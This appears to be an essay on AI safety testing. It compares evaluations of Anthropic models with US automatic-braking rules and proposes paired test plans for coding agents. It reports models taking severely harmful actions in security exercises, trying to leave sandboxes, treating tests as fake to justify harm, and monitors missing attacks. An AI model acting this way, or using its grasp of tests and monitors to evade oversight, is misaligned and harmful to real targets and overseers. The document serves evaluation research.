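If each model had 150 runs in the security exercise, the margin of error on the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is about 11 percentage points, so they are effectively tied. Mythos 5 is clearly worse than both. The second test, which measures how often models try to leave their sandbox, gives a different ranking. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of the security runs, so a tester who used only the second test would have thought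 it very safe.

In the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only in runs where they correctly said that the environment was simulated. Anthropic accepts that this makes the results hard to interpret. Another model wrote the messages from the simulated people, and if these seemed machine-written, the conclusion that the environment was simulated was fair. That other model also tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than an ordinary fixed test would give. By contrast, in 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

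Simulated tests can't measure how often a model would mistake a real target for a fake one, because every target in them is fake. Suppose a model concludes that its target is fake in 60% of simulated runs and acts harmfully in 55% of those, for an overall rate of 33%. If it wrongly drew the same conclusion about 1% of real targets and acted harmfully at the same 55% rate, it would harm about 0.55% of them. If it made that mistake with 30% of real targets, it would harm about 16.5%, and the simulated results would be the same in both cases.

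Replaying the record of a real incident partly avoids this difficulty, because the evidence in the record came from the real internet. Anthropic had other models take over in three of its records just before the harmful step, and watched what each model did next.

| Record | Original model held back | Opus 5 held back | Mythos 5.1 held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 23% | 100% | About 85% |
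| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | About 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 17% | About half | About 82% |

Opus 5 would have looked perfectly safe in a test based only on the first record and reckless in one based only on the second. The replays are also artificial, since each model took over in the middle of another model's misconduct and had only one turn. This method may become less useful because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record, and future models may learn about the incident in training and recognise it.

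Testers could also put real servers that they own on the public internet. If a model attacked one because it wrongly believed the server was simulated, the attack would harm nobody but the testers. They would have to block the model's access to every other address, and the model might notice the block and treat it as a sign of a test.

### What the newest system cards add

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, includes a measure of evaluation awareness, meaning how far a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating an audit as a test and letting this affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for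 earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The result also matters for the more widely available Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is a good one, because the effect could go either way. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Suppose 1,000 audit runs contain no serious failure. The upper bound is 0.3% if all the runs are informative. If the 43% affected by awareness reveal nothing about behaviour outside tests, only 570 useful runs remain and the bound rises to about 0.5%. Even that assumes the remaining runs are typical.

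Anthropic's scores for biased reasoning are more encouraging. On the 10-point scale described earlier, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6, with 60 simulated runs per model. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning while it trained these models, so they probably did not just learn to do well on this test.

Mythos 5.1's system card also reports on both kinds of mistake. Anthropic found that the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Reporting only the first result would have made the model look simply like an improvement.

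### The US rule on automatic braking

Regulators have written tests for both mistakes into the rules for cars. In 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. Cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). For a vehicle ahead, the braking must work at up to 90 mph, and the car must avoid a collision entirely at up to 62 mph. One pedestrian test uses a dummy that comes out from behind an obstruction. NHTSA corrected an error in that test in November 2024 (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

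Two other tests check for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own in either test. A car that responds to uncertainty by slowing gently, at 2 m/s², would still pass.

These tests are a useful minimum, but a car that doesn't brake for steel plates may still brake needlessly for a plastic bag or a shadow. The tests also reveal little about rare mistakes. Showing that a car brakes needlessly for fewer than one steel plate in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without a mistake, so evidence from cars on the road is more practical.

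Carmakers have opposed the rule from the start. Their trade group asked a federal court to review it in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA finalises the change. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment.

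NHTSA wants the delay because the technology has improved less than it expected. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. It has also asked for data on needless braking and the dangers of braking unexpectedly. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially strange when the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

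Harris and colleagues cite NHTSA's original estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. If that estimate is right, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths, though fewer if manufacturers improve their systems early. For needless braking alone to justify the delay, it would have to do comparable harm. NHTSA's request for data suggests that the agency does not yet know how much harm needless braking does.

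### A test plan

Developers can use the same six kinds of test for a car and a coding agent, although the details differ.

| Test | Driverless car | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual members of the category | A wheelchair user, someone lying in the road, someone pushing a bicycle | A live database called "test", or one that customers use once a month |
| Near-lookalikes | A mannequin, a poster of a person, a bin bag | A scratch copy with "production" in its name |
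| Conflicting evidence | Radar detects an object that the camera misses | The name suggests staging, but a shop's app uses the database |
| Long runs | A pedestrian steps out after hours of empty road | The same doubtful database turns up at action 10, 100 and 1,000 |
| Impossible tasks | The only way past a blockage is over an occupied pavement | The agent's credential fails, and an administrator's is within reach |
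| Monitoring after release | Near-collisions, and hard braking for nothing | Changes outside the task, and needless questions |

Testers should report the miss rate for each unusual group separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a detector that misses half of the wheelchair users adds only one percentage point to its overall miss rate. Showing that one group's miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, so ten groups need about 3,000.

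Tests should pair each unusual member of a protected category with a near-lookalike that isn't protected. For example, a live database called "test" should be paired with a scratch database of the same name, so that an agent can't pass both cases by always deleting or always keeping databases called "test".

Testers should run extra tests with conflicting evidence because it was the hardest kind of case in AgentAbstain, where models on average got both halves right in only 28% of pairs. They should also vary which source is wrong. If the registry is always right and the file always wrong, an agent can pass by trusting registries, and will then fail when a registry is out of date.

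Running 300 tasks of 2,000 actions each takes 600,000 actions. Testers can avoid most of these by restarting from saved points, as Anthropic did. But runs that share an opening are not independent, so 300 restarts from one point don't give the 1% bound. Anthropic is adapting its tests to include runs of thousands of turns.

Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Results from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues suggest that such a test can reveal a lot. When they blocked the official procedure, so that only a forbidden shortcut would finish the task, the share of runs in which models took a shortcut rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Each impossible task in the test needs a solvable counterpart, as in training.

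Developers should keep some of these tests out of training and replace them regularly, since a model trained on a test may just learn the answers to it. They also need to test the monitors they will rely on after release. Anthropic's new live monitors can halt a run, and they reliably caught the behaviour in the company's incidents. Another monitor reviews records afterwards. Mythos 5's reasoning misled it, and it would probably have missed the research model's attack too if that model had not itself described the harm.

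Even a good monitor raises many false alarms when misses are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day and 100 of them are misses. A monitor that catches 80% of the misses and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would produce 80 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. A second check that kept 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones would leave 76 correct flags and about 100 false ones, which a few people could review. Anthropic used two stages when it widened its search for incidents to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

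A developer can estimate how many misses a monitor overlooks by planting known ones in the records. If the monitor finds 80 of 100 planted misses, it probably overlooks about one real miss for every four it finds, provided that real misses are as easy to spot as planted ones. The developer should also sample refusals, questions and abandoned tasks, because users may stop using an overcautious agent without reporting a false alarm. Each confirmed miss or false alarm can become a new paired test for the next version.
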